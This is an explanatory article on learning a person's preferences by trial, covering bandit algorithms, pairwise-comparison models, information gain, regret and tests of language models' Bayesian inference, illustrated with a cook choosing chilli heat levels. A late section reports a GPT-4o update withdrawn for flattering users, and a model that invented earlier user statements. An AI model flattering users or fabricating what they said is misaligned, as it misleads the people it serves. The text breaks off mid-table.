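# Learning a person's preferences by trial: exploration costs and the limits of repeated feedback

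## How learning by trial works and what it assumes

Preference learning by trial is a way for an agent to find out what a person values. The agent offers her options, observes how she responds, and chooses each new offer based on her responses so far. "Agent" here means any system that chooses the offers, such as a film service, a medical advice program or a robot. Psychologists, economists and computer scientists have all built versions of the method, which is now used in recommender systems, assistive devices and the training of language models.

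Take an agent that cooks dinner for one person and does not know how much chilli she likes. It can make the same dish at five heat levels, from 0 (none) to 4 (very hot). These levels are its options, and they are graded options because they lie in order along one scale. A trial is one dinner followed by her response.

Before the first dinner, the agent has only a belief, which gives each level a probability of being her favourite. Suppose that cooking for other people has left it with the probabilities in the second column of the table below. It offers level 2, the most likely favourite, and she leaves half the plate. To learn from this, the agent needs a response model, a formula for the probability of each response given what she likes. Suppose it uses a crude one, in which she finishes her plate with probability 0.9 at her favourite level, 0.6 one level away, 0.3 two levels away and 0.1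 beyond that. An unfinished plate at level 2 then has a probability of only 0.1 if level 2 is her favourite, but 0.7 if her favourite is 0 or 4. The agent applies Bayes' rule by multiplying each level's starting probability by the probability of an unfinished plate if that level is her favourite, then rescaling the results to add up to 100 per cent.

| Favourite level | Before any dinner | After she leaves level 2 unfinished | After she then finishes level 1 |
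|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 21% | 21% |
| 1 | 30% | 35% | 54% |
| 2 | 35% | 10% | 11% |
| 3 | 20% | 24% | 12% |
| 4 | 5% | 10% | 2% |

The half-eaten plate is strong evidence against level 2 being her favourite, but it doesn't show whether the dish was too hot or too mild, so the agent shifts probability towards both milder and hotter levels. It then works out how likely she is to finish each level at the next dinner. Level 1 has the highest chance, at 58 per cent. Level 2 still has a 54 per cent chance because it is only one step from both of the likelier favourites. The agent cooks level 1, she finishes it, and the agent updates its belief again.

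*Making Rational Decisions using Adaptive Utility Elicitation* (Chajewska, Koller and Parr, 2000) describes the same cycle for a program that advises pregnant women on prenatal tests, and adds a rule for stopping. The program computes the best recommendation under its current belief. If the expected loss from acting on it is below a set threshold, the program stops and gives the advice. Otherwise, it asks another question and revises its belief.

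On the first evening the system has only its starting belief to rely on, and that belief matters steadily less afterwards. It usually comes from data on other people. In *Agentic-Priors*, Arcanjo, Li and Stein (2026) had a language model supply it instead, by estimating such things as how much a traveller would pay to save an hour. On seven sets of choice data, this beat an uninformed starting belief by 5 to 40 percentage points in predicting people's choices before the system had seen any of them. On most of the data sets, giving the model only a description of the task worked nearly as well as including facts about the person.

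### Asking, watching and trying

The agent could ask her how hot she likes her food. Asking doesn't require a trial dinner, and it can settle matters that nobody should settle by experiment, such as whether she has a peanut allergy. But if she answers "medium", the agent can't be sure where that falls on its scale, and she may never have eaten this dish. Even with a perfectly accurate description of her taste, the agent still has to learn about the dishes. In *Provably Efficient Multi-Objective Bandit Algorithms under Preference-Centric Customization* (2025), a user tells a chat system what she wants from a film. The system uses her stated preferences as weights, but it still has to try options to learn how well each one does on the things she cares about.

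The agent could also observe choices it did not arrange. Years of restaurant receipts show what she picked when she was paying, which is some evidence of what she prefers. Suppose they all show korma, a mild curry. She may dislike heat, she may share the dish with a child, or korma may be the cheapest thing on the menu. Often the observer doesn't know what else was on the menu. One of the data sets used by Arcanjo and colleagues consists of real trips by Londoners, and somebody had to add the routes, times and costs of the transport that the travellers did not take. In the other six, survey designers had set out the alternatives.

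Records of behaviour also have gaps. Leqi, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *A Field Test of Bandit Algorithms for Recommendations*, note that people can only react to items a system has shown them, and that those who write reviews tend to hold strong opinions. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) adds that people often do not demonstrate the behaviour they would want from a machine. For example, a woman who cooks bland food for herself because she is tired may still want better food from her cook.

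Across trials, the agent can keep the dish, the portion and the hour the same and change only the heat. If her response changes consistently with the heat, heat is the likely reason, which korma receipts could not have shown, however many the agent had. But each trial uses up a real dinner, and the agent learns only about what it serves. The situation is also arranged, so she may respond to the cook as well as to the food.

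### The basic terms

Utility is a number representing how much a person values an outcome. Chajewska and colleagues assign 0 to the worst outcome, 1 to the best, and values in between to the rest. Nobody can observe utility directly, so the agent has to rely on the person's responses, such as a rating (a score she gives to one option), a choice (she takes one option over others), or behaviour like finishing a meal. A choice shows which option she prefers, but not by how much. In an example from *Online Learning with Preference Feedback* (2011), a film service recommends film A and the user rents film B, so the service learns only that she preferred B to A.

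A bandit problem is a repeated choice among options whose average payoffs are unknown and can be learned only by choosing them. The options are called "arms", after the lever of a slot machine. Lattimore and Szepesvári's *Bandit Algorithms* illustrates the difficulty with a gambler who has pulled each of two levers five times and has ten pulls left. The left lever has paid an average of 4 dollars a pull and the right 2. The left has paid 10 dollars twice, the right has paid 10 dollars once, and every other pull has paid nothing, so the difference in averages comes from one lucky pull.

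Exploitation means offering the option that now looks best, which for the gambler is the left lever. Exploration means offering an option to learn about it. How much the agent should explore depends on the horizon, the number of times it will serve the person. A cook hired for one evening has no later dinner in which to use what it learns, so it should serve its best guess. A cook hired for a year can try level 4 at an early dinner and accept some regret, the total value lost by not having offered the best option from the start.

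### Where the method came from

In 1930 the psychologist Louis Leon Thurstone asked people to choose between imagined bundles of hats, shoes and coats, and used their answers to draw curves joining the bundles that a person valued equally. Three years later William R. Thompson published the first article on what became the bandit problem. He was thinking of medical trials, and it seemed cruel to him to run one to its end without shifting patients towards the treatment that was doing better.

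The statistician Frederick Mosteller worked on both lines of research. In 1948–49, he and Philip Nogee ran an experiment to measure the utility of money, and concluded that this was possible. *Measuring the Economizing Mind in the 1940s and 1950s* (Moscati, 2016) reconstructs the history of this experiment and one other. According to Lattimore and Szepesvári, Mosteller and Robert Bush studied in the 1950s how mice learn which end of a T-shaped maze holds food, then had a two-lever machine built to give human subjects the same kind of choice, and the problem was named after that machine.

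Economists turned choice experiments into a practical tool. By his own account in ACCESS Magazine, Daniel McFadden drew on Thurstone and others to build discrete-choice analysis, which predicts the probability of each choice from the attributes of the options. Marketing researchers used a variant called conjoint analysis. *Your Reviews Replicate You* (2026) recounts that respondents at first scored whole product descriptions and in later versions picked one product out of several, which is closer to shopping.

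Decision-support systems introduced an estimate of one person's preferences that was revised after every answer. Clinicians had been recommending prenatal testing to all women above 35, as if these women all had the same utility function. Chajewska and colleagues found that the best course depended considerably on how a woman felt about a miscarriage and about having a child with Down's syndrome. Recommender systems then made this cycle of trial and response routine. Netflix, for instance, chooses which films to put at the top of a page, then records whether the viewer watches or likes them.

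Language models are a recent addition. In the version described in *Machine Learning from Human Preferences*, a Stanford course, the system drafts several answers to a request, picks two to show the user, asks which she prefers and updates its model of her. Perhaps the closest parallel to the chilli problem is in robotics. *Online Learning from Human Feedback with Applications to Exoskeleton Gait Optimization* (Novoseller, 2021) describes an algorithm that adjusts the step length of a walking exoskeleton, a wearable robot that moves the legs, by asking the wearer to compare gaits. After 20 trials with each of three people, it arrived at similar but distinct gaits.

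### The argument for repeating trials

All these systems draw on one argument, though they rarely write it out in full:

1. Fixed average: each option has a fixed average response for this person.
2. Independence: repeated responses to an option are independent draws around that average.
3. Measurement: the average measures how much she values the option.
4. Budget: the agent can afford enough trials.

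Therefore repeated trials find the option that she values most.

The step from premises to conclusion rests on the law of large numbers, a theorem about averages. Let $X_1, \dots, X_n$ be her ratings of $n$ dinners at level 3, each an independent draw with mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$. Their average $\bar X_n$ has the same mean, but its variance is only $\sigma^2/n$, because high and low draws increasingly cancel out. For any margin of error $\varepsilon$, Chebyshev's inequality then gives

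$$P(|\bar X_n - \mu| \ge \varepsilon) \le \frac{\sigma^2}{n\varepsilon^2},$$

and the right-hand side shrinks towards zero as $n$ grows. If her ratings out of ten scatter with a standard deviation of 1.5, the average of 4 dinners typically misses the true figure by about 0.75, the average of 25 dinners by 0.3, and the average of 100 by 0.15. The same holds at every heat level. Once each of the five averages lies closer to its true value than half the gap between her favourite and the runner-up, the favourite must come out on top.

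Suppose the favourite beats the runner-up by one full point, and the agent serves all five levels equally often. To bring the chance that the runner-up looks better below 5 per cent, the agent needs about 13 dinners at each level, or 65 in all. If the gap is half a point, it needs 49 at each level, or eight months of dinners. An agent that drops the hopeless levels early will need fewer. Still, Novoseller quotes graphics researchers who say that more than 50 queries to one user would be unacceptable.

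The theorem uses only the fixed average and the independence. Lattimore and Szepesvári call a bandit problem with both properties "stochastic stationary", and warn that the assumption may be too restrictive for some applications. The assumption is still standard. In the choice model used by Arcanjo and colleagues, each user has the same preferences in every task, and her choices are independent given those preferences. Leqi and colleagues think that fixed averages may have suited the medical experiments behind early bandit research, but doubt that they suit people choosing restaurants.

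Each premise has everyday exceptions. A song that a person loves on Monday can annoy her by Friday if the radio plays it every hour, and the average of her ratings for the week then doesn't reflect how she felt on either day. Boredom like this passes after a break, but adaptation lasts, as when someone gives up sugar in coffee and comes to like it that way. In both cases, the average depends on how often and in what order the agent made its offers.

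Independence fails when she answers "seven" tonight because she remembers answering "seven" yesterday. Thirty such answers may contain little more information than the first. Even if the correlation between any two of her ratings of a dish is only 0.2, the agent learns no more about her average rating from a thousand dinners than it would from five independent ratings.

The measurement premise fails for a polite guest who clears her plate at every level because she thinks it rude to leave food. Her responses never vary, so nothing in the record looks wrong, and further dinners only make the agent's estimate of her politeness more exact, without revealing which level she prefers.

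A couple choosing their wedding menu has a small budget of trials. They can taste a few sauces on a free afternoon, but they will serve the dinner only once, so they can't use the guests' reactions to choose a better menu next time.

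## What a response says about what the person values

Ratings, choices and behaviour are all evidence of how much a person values a dish, but they differ in how much they reveal and how they can mislead.

The agent can't learn much from a person's first rating without knowing how she uses the scale, even though a rating seems to give more information than other responses. Some people give seven out of ten to any acceptable dinner, while others keep it for the best meal of the month. Two ratings from the same person are easier to use. If she gives level 1 a seven and level 3 a five, the gap doesn't depend on how generous she is. But she has to use the scale the same way on both evenings, and a superb dinner on Tuesday can lower Wednesday's rating from a seven to a six.

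A diner who tastes two dishes side by side and picks one doesn't need a rating scale. Zhao and Jun (2026), in *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning*, write that people who judge language models' answers usually compare two answers instead of scoring each one, because comparisons are typically easier and more reliable. They assume this without testing it. The drawback of comparing is that the cook has to make two dishes.

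When the options differ in more than one way, a choice also doesn't show why she made it. Suppose the milder curry she picked also had more coconut. The cook could serve several more dinners to learn whether the mildness or the coconut mattered to her, or it could use the shortcut in *From Weights to Words* (2026). After each choice, that system shows the person short statements of what it would infer, such as that she loves some feature or would prefer to skip it, and she confirms or corrects them.

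Observing her behaviour takes no extra effort from her, and she may act more naturally when nobody is asking. How much it reveals depends on the situation she was in. Laidlaw and Russell (2021), in *Uncertain Decisions Facilitate Better Preference Learning*, use the example of an emergency doctor who must decide whether to treat a patient for a heart attack. The doctor treats whenever the probability of a heart attack exceeds some threshold, which is low if she dreads missing one and high if she dreads treating people needlessly. If every patient arrived with a conclusive test result, all doctors would act alike, and no number of records would reveal the threshold. In doubtful cases, doctors with different priorities act differently. Laidlaw and Russell prove that halving the error in the estimated threshold takes about twice as many decisions, and twice as many again if borderline cases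 are half as common. The same is true of the restaurant receipts. If a woman orders korma when the only other curry is a phaal, one of the hottest there is, the cook learns very little about how much heat she likes.

### From one choice to a belief

The usual response model for pairwise choices is the Bradley–Terry model, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. If the person assigns utilities $u_A$ and $u_B$ to two options, then

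$$P(A \text{ chosen over } B) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(u_A-u_B)}}.$$

When the utilities are equal, she picks each option with probability 0.5. When A is better by 1, she picks it with probability 0.73, and when A is better by 2, with probability 0.88. So under this model, she makes mistakes mostly between options she values almost equally.

The formula uses only the difference between the utilities, so no number of choices between two dishes can show whether she loves both or merely tolerates them. The unit of utility is also defined only by how consistently she chooses. A gap of 2, for example, means that she picks the better dish 88 per cent of the time. A careless taster with strong preferences can therefore produce the same record as a careful taster with weak ones.

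Now let the cook use the model. It believes that her ideal heat is level 1, 2 or 3, each equally likely, and that utility falls by one for every level away from the ideal. She tastes levels 1 and 3 and chooses level 1. Bayes' rule gives the new probability of each ideal:

$$P(\text{ideal} \mid \text{choice}) = \frac{P(\text{choice} \mid \text{ideal})\,P(\text{ideal})}{P(\text{choice})}.$$

| Ideal level | Probability before | Utility of level 1 minus utility of level 3 | Probability of choosing level 1 | Probability after |
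|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.33 | 2 | 0.88 | 0.59 |
| 2 | 0.33 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.33 |
| 3 | 0.33 | −2 | 0.12 | 0.08 |

Since the three ideals started out equally likely, the cook can divide each entry in the fourth column by the column's total, 1.5. The probability of level 2 stays at one third. If level 2 is her ideal, the two dishes are equally far from it, so she has an even chance of choosing level 1, which is the same chance the cook gave that choice before she answered.

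*Inference-Time Personalized Alignment with a Few User Preference Queries* (Pădurean, Kamalaruban and colleagues, 2025) makes a stronger assumption, that the user's comparisons are free of error. Its system uses them to pick one of several responses that a language model has written to a request, such as what to cook for dinner. Under this assumption, her choice of level 1 over level 3 would rule out an ideal of 3. Each choice then removes more possibilities, so the system can stop after fewer questions than a version that allows for mistakes. But if her ideal is level 3, Bradley–Terry still gives her a 12 per cent chance of picking level 1. If she did, the system would drop her favourite, at least until a later choice contradicted that one.

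### Choosing the next comparison

The cook could have offered other pairs. To compare them, it needs a measure of how uncertain it is, and the standard one is entropy:

$$H = -\sum_i p_i \log_2 p_i.$$

Entropy is measured in bits, where one bit is the uncertainty in one toss of a fair coin. Three equally likely ideals have an entropy of 1.58 bits. After she chooses level 1 over level 3, the entropy is 1.27 bits. It would also be 1.27 bits if she chose level 3, so the cook's expected information gain from the question is about 0.32 bits. Choosing queries by information gain means calculating this expected gain for every possible question and asking the one with the highest.

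There is a second way to calculate the gain, which shows where it comes from:

$$\text{information gain} = H(\text{response}) - \sum_i P(i)\,H(\text{response} \mid \text{ideal } i).$$

The first term is the cook's uncertainty about which dish she will choose. The second is the uncertainty that would remain even if the cook knew her ideal, because she is not perfectly consistent. For levels 1 and 3, the terms are 1 bit and 0.68 bits. The table gives the result for several pairs, along with the two dishes' average distance from her ideal, which is a rough measure of how much she will dislike the tasting.

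| Pair of levels | Expected information (bits) | Average distance from her ideal (levels) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 and 3 | 0.32 | 1.0 |
| 0 and 4 | 0.32 | 2.0 |
| 0 and 3 | 0.28 | 1.5 |
| 1 and 2 | 0.14 | 0.8 |
| 3 and 4 | 0 | 1.5 |

The cook learns nothing from the comparison in the last row. The cook can't be sure which level she will pick, but the probability that she picks level 3 is 73 per cent under all three ideals, so her answer can't help to distinguish them. As a general rule, *Machine Learning from Human Preferences* recommends asking where the model is uncertain but the person can give a clear answer.

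Levels 0 and 4 are just as informative as levels 1 and 3 because, for each possible ideal, the two pairs have the same gap in utility. The dishes at levels 0 and 4 are twice as far from what she likes, but an agent that considers only information gain has no reason to avoid them. Information gain also doesn't measure how much an answer would improve later dinners, which is called the value of information.

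Zhao and Jun recommend asking about near-ties, even though she can answer other questions more clearly, because their goal is to predict the winner of every possible pair. Once the evidence shows which option she prefers, more questions about that pair are unnecessary, even if the size of the gap is still uncertain. A pair that could go either way needs more answers. The cook has a narrower goal, so if levels 0 and 4 are close rivals for last place, it doesn't need to find out which one she likes less.

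Repeating a question also gives less information each time. After her first choice, a second tasting of levels 1 and 3 gives about 0.20 bits, and only if she chooses afresh instead of repeating her first answer. Li, Chang and Garcia (2026), in *Learning What to Ask and What to Believe*, built an agent that recommends films after asking ten such questions, each chosen by information gain. On 6 per cent of its turns, it asked about a pair that the user had already judged. Its response model allowed for mistaken answers, so repeats were expected to be informative. But the user was a program that never made mistakes, so every repeat wasted a question. Repeats would also be wasted on a person who remembers yesterday's answer and sticks to it.

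### Why an ordered scale needs fewer trials

The cook has learned something about level 2 without serving it, because it assumed that the levels are in order and that her enjoyment has a single peak. If the five options were unrelated dishes, the cook could not use her choice between two of them to learn about the other three.

Suppose she never makes a mistake. With five unrelated dishes, each comparison eliminates one, so the cook needs four to find her favourite. With heat levels, it can start by comparing levels 2 and 3. If she prefers level 2, her peak must be at level 2 or below, so this comparison eliminates both levels 3 and 4. The cook then compares levels 1 and 2 and, if she prefers level 1, levels 0 and 1. Three comparisons are always enough. The saving is larger with more levels. On a scale of 100 levels, the cook would need 7 comparisons instead of 99.

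This is binary search. According to *Machine Learning from Human Preferences*, the number of questions it needs to reach a precision of $\varepsilon$ grows like $\log(1/\varepsilon)$, while general estimation in two dimensions needs a number that grows like $1/\varepsilon^2$. To become ten times more precise, binary search needs three or four more questions, while the general method needs a hundred times as many. According to the course, binary search can also be made to work with unreliable answers. These slow it down, especially near the end, when the remaining levels are adjacent and hardest for her to tell apart.

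All of this assumes that the person's preferences have one peak. Some people like their food either plain or fiery and dislike anything in between. Such a person would choose level 0 over level 1, and the cook would conclude that it never needs to try level 4.

### How well language models make the inference

Bayes' rule is easy to apply with three possible ideals and a formula. But a language model acting as an assistant usually has only the conversation, and has to infer the user's taste from her earlier choices. Qiu, Sha and colleagues (2025), in *Bayesian Teaching Enables Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models*, tested whether models can do this in a setting where the researchers could calculate the right answer exactly.

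In Qiu and colleagues' task, the assistant sees three flights that differ in departure time, duration, number of stops and price, and recommends one. The user then reveals which flight she wanted, and the conversation ends after five rounds. The users are simulated. Each has a fixed set of likes and dislikes, drawn from 624 possible sets, and always picks the flight that fits them best. For comparison, the researchers wrote a program, the Bayesian assistant, that starts with all 624 sets equally likely and applies Bayes' rule after every round. They also had people act as the assistant for 48 of the users. The table gives the percentage of correct recommendations on new flights, where guessing would get 33 percent.

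| Assistant | After one round | After five rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B, untrained on the task | 37 | 37 |
| People | 39 | 47 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro, untrained on the task | 45 | 51 |
| Gemma 2 9B, trained on users' true choices | 50 | 61 |
| Gemma 2 9B, trained on the Bayesian assistant's recommendations | 57 | 76 |
| Bayesian assistant | 58 | 81 |

Most of the untrained models hardly improved after the first round, and giving them 30 rounds instead of five didn't help much, but training did. Oddly, Gemma learned more from the Bayesian assistant's recommendations, which were often wrong, than from the users' actual choices. A likely reason is that early in a conversation, the user's choice depends on preferences that can't yet be inferred, so a model trained to reproduce it learns to be certain without evidence. The Bayesian assistant's recommendation is the best guess possible from the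 evidence so far.

In October 2026, Tsvilodub, Waldis and colleagues re-examined these models in *Bayesian Fine-Tuning Yields Language Models That Are as Bayesian as Their Beliefs Allow* to see what the two kinds of training had changed. This time they counted how often each model agreed with the Bayesian assistant, whether or not the user did. The Gemma model trained on the assistant's recommendations agreed 84 per cent of the time and the one trained on true choices 69 per cent, while the untrained model stayed near the one-third expected from guessing. The trained models agreed with the assistant about as often when the researchers made one of the user's choices random, but less often when they made three random.

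Tsvilodub and colleagues then used simple statistical classifiers to read each model's estimate of the user's taste from its internal activity, and put that estimate into the exact formula for choosing a flight. Agreement rose by 9 points for the model trained on true choices, but by only 2 for the other model. So the model trained on true choices had learned more about the user than it used in its recommendations.

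These trained models are small, with 7 to 9 billion parameters, and a larger one does better at a similar task. In the film task that Li and colleagues used, a simulated user has hidden weights for eight attributes of films. The assistant asks her to compare ten pairs of films she has seen, then recommends one of 40 she hasn't. It scores 100 if it finds her favourite, and guessing scores about 50. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 84.3, and a program that applied Bayes' rule almost exactly scored 96.5. Gemini 2.5 Pro dates from 2025, so current models may score higher.

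Li and colleagues also trained a small model to imitate a Bayesian questioner. When it learned only the questions and the final recommendation, it found the user's favourite film in 8.5 per cent of conversations. Its questions were reasonably good, since a Bayesian program could draw much better conclusions from the same answers, but the model could not combine the answers itself. After Li and colleagues trained it to write down its estimate of the user's weights during the conversation, it succeeded in 34.5 per cent. A model trained the same way on randomly chosen questions reached only 17.6 per cent.

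Arcanjo and colleagues tested a language model on seven data sets of real choices. They put a user's earlier choices into the model's prompt and compared its predictions with those of a Bayesian learner given the same choices. On four of the data sets, the language model fell further behind as the choices accumulated, by up to 17 percentage points. On the other three, it improved about as fast as the Bayesian learner but started lower.

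It is also unclear how well the skill transfers to new tasks. Qiu and colleagues trained models on flights, and the models got better at recommending hotels and at choosing products in a simulated web shop. But when Li and colleagues trained models on two kinds of puzzle, the models did no better than an untrained one on a third kind. This may be because hotels resemble flights much more closely than decoding a circuit resembles recommending a film.

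### Questions for a new user

The agent can ask a new user fewer questions by drawing on what it knows about other people. *Cold-Start Personalization via Bayesian Adaptive Questioning* (Bose, Li and colleagues, 2026) presents a system called CAPE that does this for the style of an AI assistant's answers. CAPE first learns from other users' complete profiles which preferences go together. For instance, people who want detailed explanations often want worked examples too. CAPE then uses each answer from the new user to update its predictions about all the preferences it has not asked about. In one example, a user rejects a conversational tone, and CAPE next asks whether she wants formal definitions.

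CAPE asked five questions about 15 possible features of an answer, of which a typical user cared about two to four. Bose and colleagues scored the resulting answers on a scale where 0 is an answer written with no knowledge of the user and 100 is one written with the user's full profile. CAPE, whose preference model has only about 12,000 parameters, averaged 80.8. A language model with 8 billion parameters, trained by reinforcement learning to ask its own questions, averaged 68.5. It was rewarded only for the final answer, so the reward did not distinguish useful questions from useless ones. On mathematics problems, it asked every user the same questions.

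A system that asks nothing and gives everyone an answer written for the average user scored between 72 and 82 on the four sets of tasks, or about 75.5 overall. CAPE's five questions added roughly 5 points, so most of its score came from knowing what people in general want. Choosing the questions based on earlier answers, instead of at random, saved about one question in six. The questions matter most for someone with unusual tastes.

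### Whether responses measure what she values

Nearly all of these users were computer programs that answered from a fixed list of preferences. The experimenters had built in the premise that a person's average response to an option measures how much she values it, so the premise held. Simulated users can also be too agreeable. When Bose and colleagues used simulated users that elaborated on their answers, the model trained by reinforcement learning began to invent earlier statements by the user, and the simulated user accepted them.

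Qiu and colleagues repeated their flight task with 500 people. Each participant first stated their preferences about price, stops and so on, then chose one of three flights in each of five rounds. Every assistant, including the exact Bayesian one, did much worse than it had with simulated users. The participants' choices didn't always fit the preferences they had stated, and no assistant could have predicted them with high accuracy.

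Suppose a woman says that price matters most to her and then picks the expensive direct flight. She may have clicked carelessly, in which case the agent should trust what she said. Or she may have misjudged herself, and the choice is the better evidence. Or both may be accurate, and the model of her taste is too crude. The model in the flight task, for example, can represent a preference for early or late departures, but not for mid-morning ones. More generally, Laidlaw and Russell explain that an observer can hardly tell a person who pursues one goal badly from one who pursues another goal well. They show that the observer can still recover the goal in some cases, but only by making assumptions about how the person falls short, such as which facts she ignores.

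A simpler test is to ask for the same response twice. In *I Like It... I Like It Not* (2009), Xavier Amatriain, Josep Pujol and Nuria Oliver had people rate the same films in three sessions. A person's two ratings of a film typically differed by 0.56 to 0.82 stars out of five, depending on the comparison. If both ratings contain the same amount of independent noise, a typical difference of 0.8 stars means that each rating is off from the person's actual opinion by about 0.57 stars. Even predictions based on a person's exact opinion of every film would typically miss their next ratings by about that much.

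Anyone who collects judgements of AI answers can run the same check by showing a rater the same two answers a week later with their positions swapped. If she picks the one on the left both times, she is responding to the layout. Passing the check shows only that a rater is consistent. Her choices may not reflect what she values, just as a guest who always clears her plate may do so out of politeness rather than because she likes the food.

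Repeated feedback doesn't correct an error that occurs every time, and one source of such errors is the difference between an immediate reaction and a considered judgement. Jon Kleinberg, Sendhil Mullainathan and Manish Raghavan model this difference in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (2022). Their user has an impulsive side and a reflective side. As she scrolls through a feed, her impulsive side may carry on to the next item. Her reflective side decides whether more would be worth her time only when the impulsive side doesn't carry on. The platform measures how long she stays. If it fills the feed with items that are harder to stop watching, she stays longer but may, on reflection, value the session less. A cook that counts finished plates could make the same mistake. It might learn that a diner finishes her food when it contains more salt and sugar, and keep adding both,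 while she lies awake thirsty and wishes she had eaten less.

In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, within days of releasing it, because the model had begun to flatter users and agree with them too readily. OpenAI wrote that it had focused too much on short-term feedback. The update had added a training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and the company thought this had weakened the main reward, which had been limiting flattery. OpenAI had made several changes at once, so the episode doesn't show how much harm the ratings did by themselves. But they could mislead, because a user who presses thumbs-up on reading an answer is reporting how it feels to read, before she has acted on the advice or found out whether it was any good.

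The cook could ask her twice, once at the table and once the next morning. Her morning answer takes in more, including how she slept, but it may be worse evidence. By then the pleasure of the meal has faded, and she may report what she thinks she ought to like, or make up an opinion because someone asked for one. If she loves level 4 at the table and regrets it at breakfast, the cook has two sincere responses that favor different dinners. More trials would show how often that happens, but not how much weight each response should get. Unless she decides that herself, the agent's designer will have decided it for her.

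## Exploration against exploitation

Suppose the person decides that her rating at the table, out of ten, is the response that counts. Suppose also that her average rating for each heat level never changes. The cook still has to decide how many dinners to use for finding the best level, because she has to eat every dinner it cooks as a test.

Regret puts a number on that cost. Write $\mu(a)$ for her average rating of level $a$, and $\mu^*$ for the highest of the five averages. If the cook serves level $a_t$ on evening $t$, its regret after $T$ evenings, as the textbook *Introduction to Multi-Armed Bandits* (2019) defines it, is

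$$R(T)=\mu^*\,T-\sum_{t=1}^{T}\mu(a_t).$$

The sum contains her averages instead of the ratings she actually gave, so a lucky evening with a bad dish doesn't reduce the regret. The cook can't compute its own regret, because it doesn't know the averages. Researchers can, when they test a method on simulated people whose averages they have set themselves. Let hers be these:

| Heat level | Average rating | Regret from serving it once |
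|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 3 |
| 1 | 6 | 1 |
| 2 | 7 | 0 |
| 3 | 5 | 2 |
| 4 | 2 | 5 |

Serving each level once costs 11 points, and the cook learns little from it if her ratings of the same dish scatter with a standard deviation of 2 points. Level 2 beats level 1 by one point. After $n$ servings of each, the difference between their two averages has a standard error of $2\sqrt{2/n}$, so for the gap to equal two standard errors the cook needs

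$$2\times 2\sqrt{2/n}=1, \quad\text{or}\quad n=32.$$

If the cook serves each of the five levels 32 times, it uses 160 dinners and loses 352 points. A cook that served level 1 every evening for a year, and never found out about level 2, would lose 365 points.

Most of the 352 points are lost on levels that are clearly worse than the best. A gap of $\Delta$ points takes about $32/\Delta^2$ servings of each level to detect, so the cook can rule out level 4 against the best level after about two servings of each, level 0 after four and level 3 after eight. Only level 1 needs all 32. A cook that drops each level as soon as it can will typically lose about 70 points over 78 dinners. The textbook calls this method successive elimination and uses a stricter test than two standard errors, because a cook that checks its averages every evening has many chances to be misled by one of them.

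### How precise the answer should be

The contest between levels 1 and 2 accounts for 32 of those 70 points, and whether it is worth finishing depends on the horizon. Suppose the cook knows that one of the two levels is better by one point, but not which. It serves each level $n$ times, then serves the one with the higher average for the rest of the $T$ dinners. Its expected regret is

$$n+(T-2n)\,\Phi\!\left(-\sqrt{n/8}\right).$$

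The first term is the loss from serving the worse level during the comparison. In the second term, $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution, which gives the probability that the worse level comes out ahead by luck. More servings raise the first term and lower the second.

| Dinners in all | Best number of servings of each level | Expected regret | Expected regret from guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
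| 7 | 1 | 3 | 3.5 |
| 30 | 4 | 9 | 15 |
| 365 | 25 | 37 | 183 |
| 3,650 | 56 | 70 | 1,825 |

The usual standard of two standard errors happens to be about right for a year. It is far too strict for a month, because meeting it takes 64 dinners and a month has only 30, and it is too lax for ten years.

A cook seldom knows the size of the gap. Detecting a gap of half a point takes 128 servings of each level, while detecting a gap of a tenth of a point takes 3,200 of each, or more than 17 years of dinners. With the smaller gap, eating the worse level for a whole year would lose her less than 37 points in total. A cook that spent a year only comparing two levels could not reliably detect a gap below about 0.4 points, and it would need four times as many dinners to detect a gap half that size. The cook should therefore choose how precise to be based on how many dinners it will serve, and treat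 two levels as equally good once any remaining difference is too small to justify more searching.

### Four ways to choose the next dinner

The simplest policy, which computer scientists call the greedy choice, is to serve whichever level has the best average so far. This policy can stick with the wrong level permanently. Suppose level 2 gets a 5 on an evening when she is tired, and level 1 gets a 6. The cook serves level 1 again, its average settles around 6, and the cook never serves level 2 again. From then on the cook loses a point every evening, so its regret grows in proportion to $T$. *A survey on multi-player bandits* (2022) gives the same explanation for the greedy method's linear regret.

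**Explore-then-commit** separates the two activities in time. The cook serves each of the $K$ levels $N$ times, picks the one with the highest average and serves it from then on. To choose $N$ without knowing the gaps, the cook can reason as follows. Exploring costs at most about $KN$, if one dinner can lose at most one unit. After $N$ servings, the averages are off by roughly $1/\sqrt{N}$, so the cook may commit to a level that is worse by that much and pay for it at nearly every later dinner. The total is roughly

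$$KN+\frac{T}{\sqrt{N}},$$

which is smallest when $N$ is near $(T/K)^{2/3}$. Regret then grows like $T^{2/3}$, with a small logarithmic factor on top.

**Epsilon-greedy** spreads the exploration out. Each evening, the cook serves the current favourite with probability $1-\varepsilon$ and a level chosen at random with probability $\varepsilon$. A random dinner scores on average 2.2 points below this person's favourite. With $\varepsilon=0.1$, the cook therefore loses 0.22 points an evening, or 80 points a year, even long after finding her favourite. Lowering $\varepsilon$ over time reduces this loss. If $\varepsilon$ falls like $t^{-1/3}$, regret grows like $T^{2/3}$, as with explore-then-commit, but the cook doesn't have to know the horizon in advance. *Online Learning* (2018) gives a faster schedule that brings regret down to the order of $\log T$, but the cook has to know a lower bound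 on the gap between the favourite and the runner-up.

Random exploration also ignores what the cook has already learned. *A Tutorial on Thompson Sampling* (Russo, Van Roy and colleagues, 2017) illustrates this with three options. The first has succeeded in 600 of 1,000 trials, the second in 400 of 1,000, and the third in 2 of 5. Epsilon-greedy gives the second and third options the same number of exploratory trials, even though the second is almost certainly worse than the first and the third could still turn out to be the best.

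**Upper confidence bounds**, or UCB, direct the exploration to options that might still be good. The cook adds to each level's average a bonus that shrinks as it serves the level more often, then serves the level with the highest total. Suppose that after 32 dinners the record looks like this, with a bonus of two standard errors, $4/\sqrt{n}$:

| Heat level | Dinners so far | Average so far | Average plus bonus | Chance of being served next under Thompson sampling |
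|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 4.5 | 7.3 | 4% |
| 1 | 9 | 6.2 | 7.5 | 15% |
| 2 | 16 | 6.9 | 7.9 | 62% |
| 3 | 4 | 6.0 | 8.0 | 18% |
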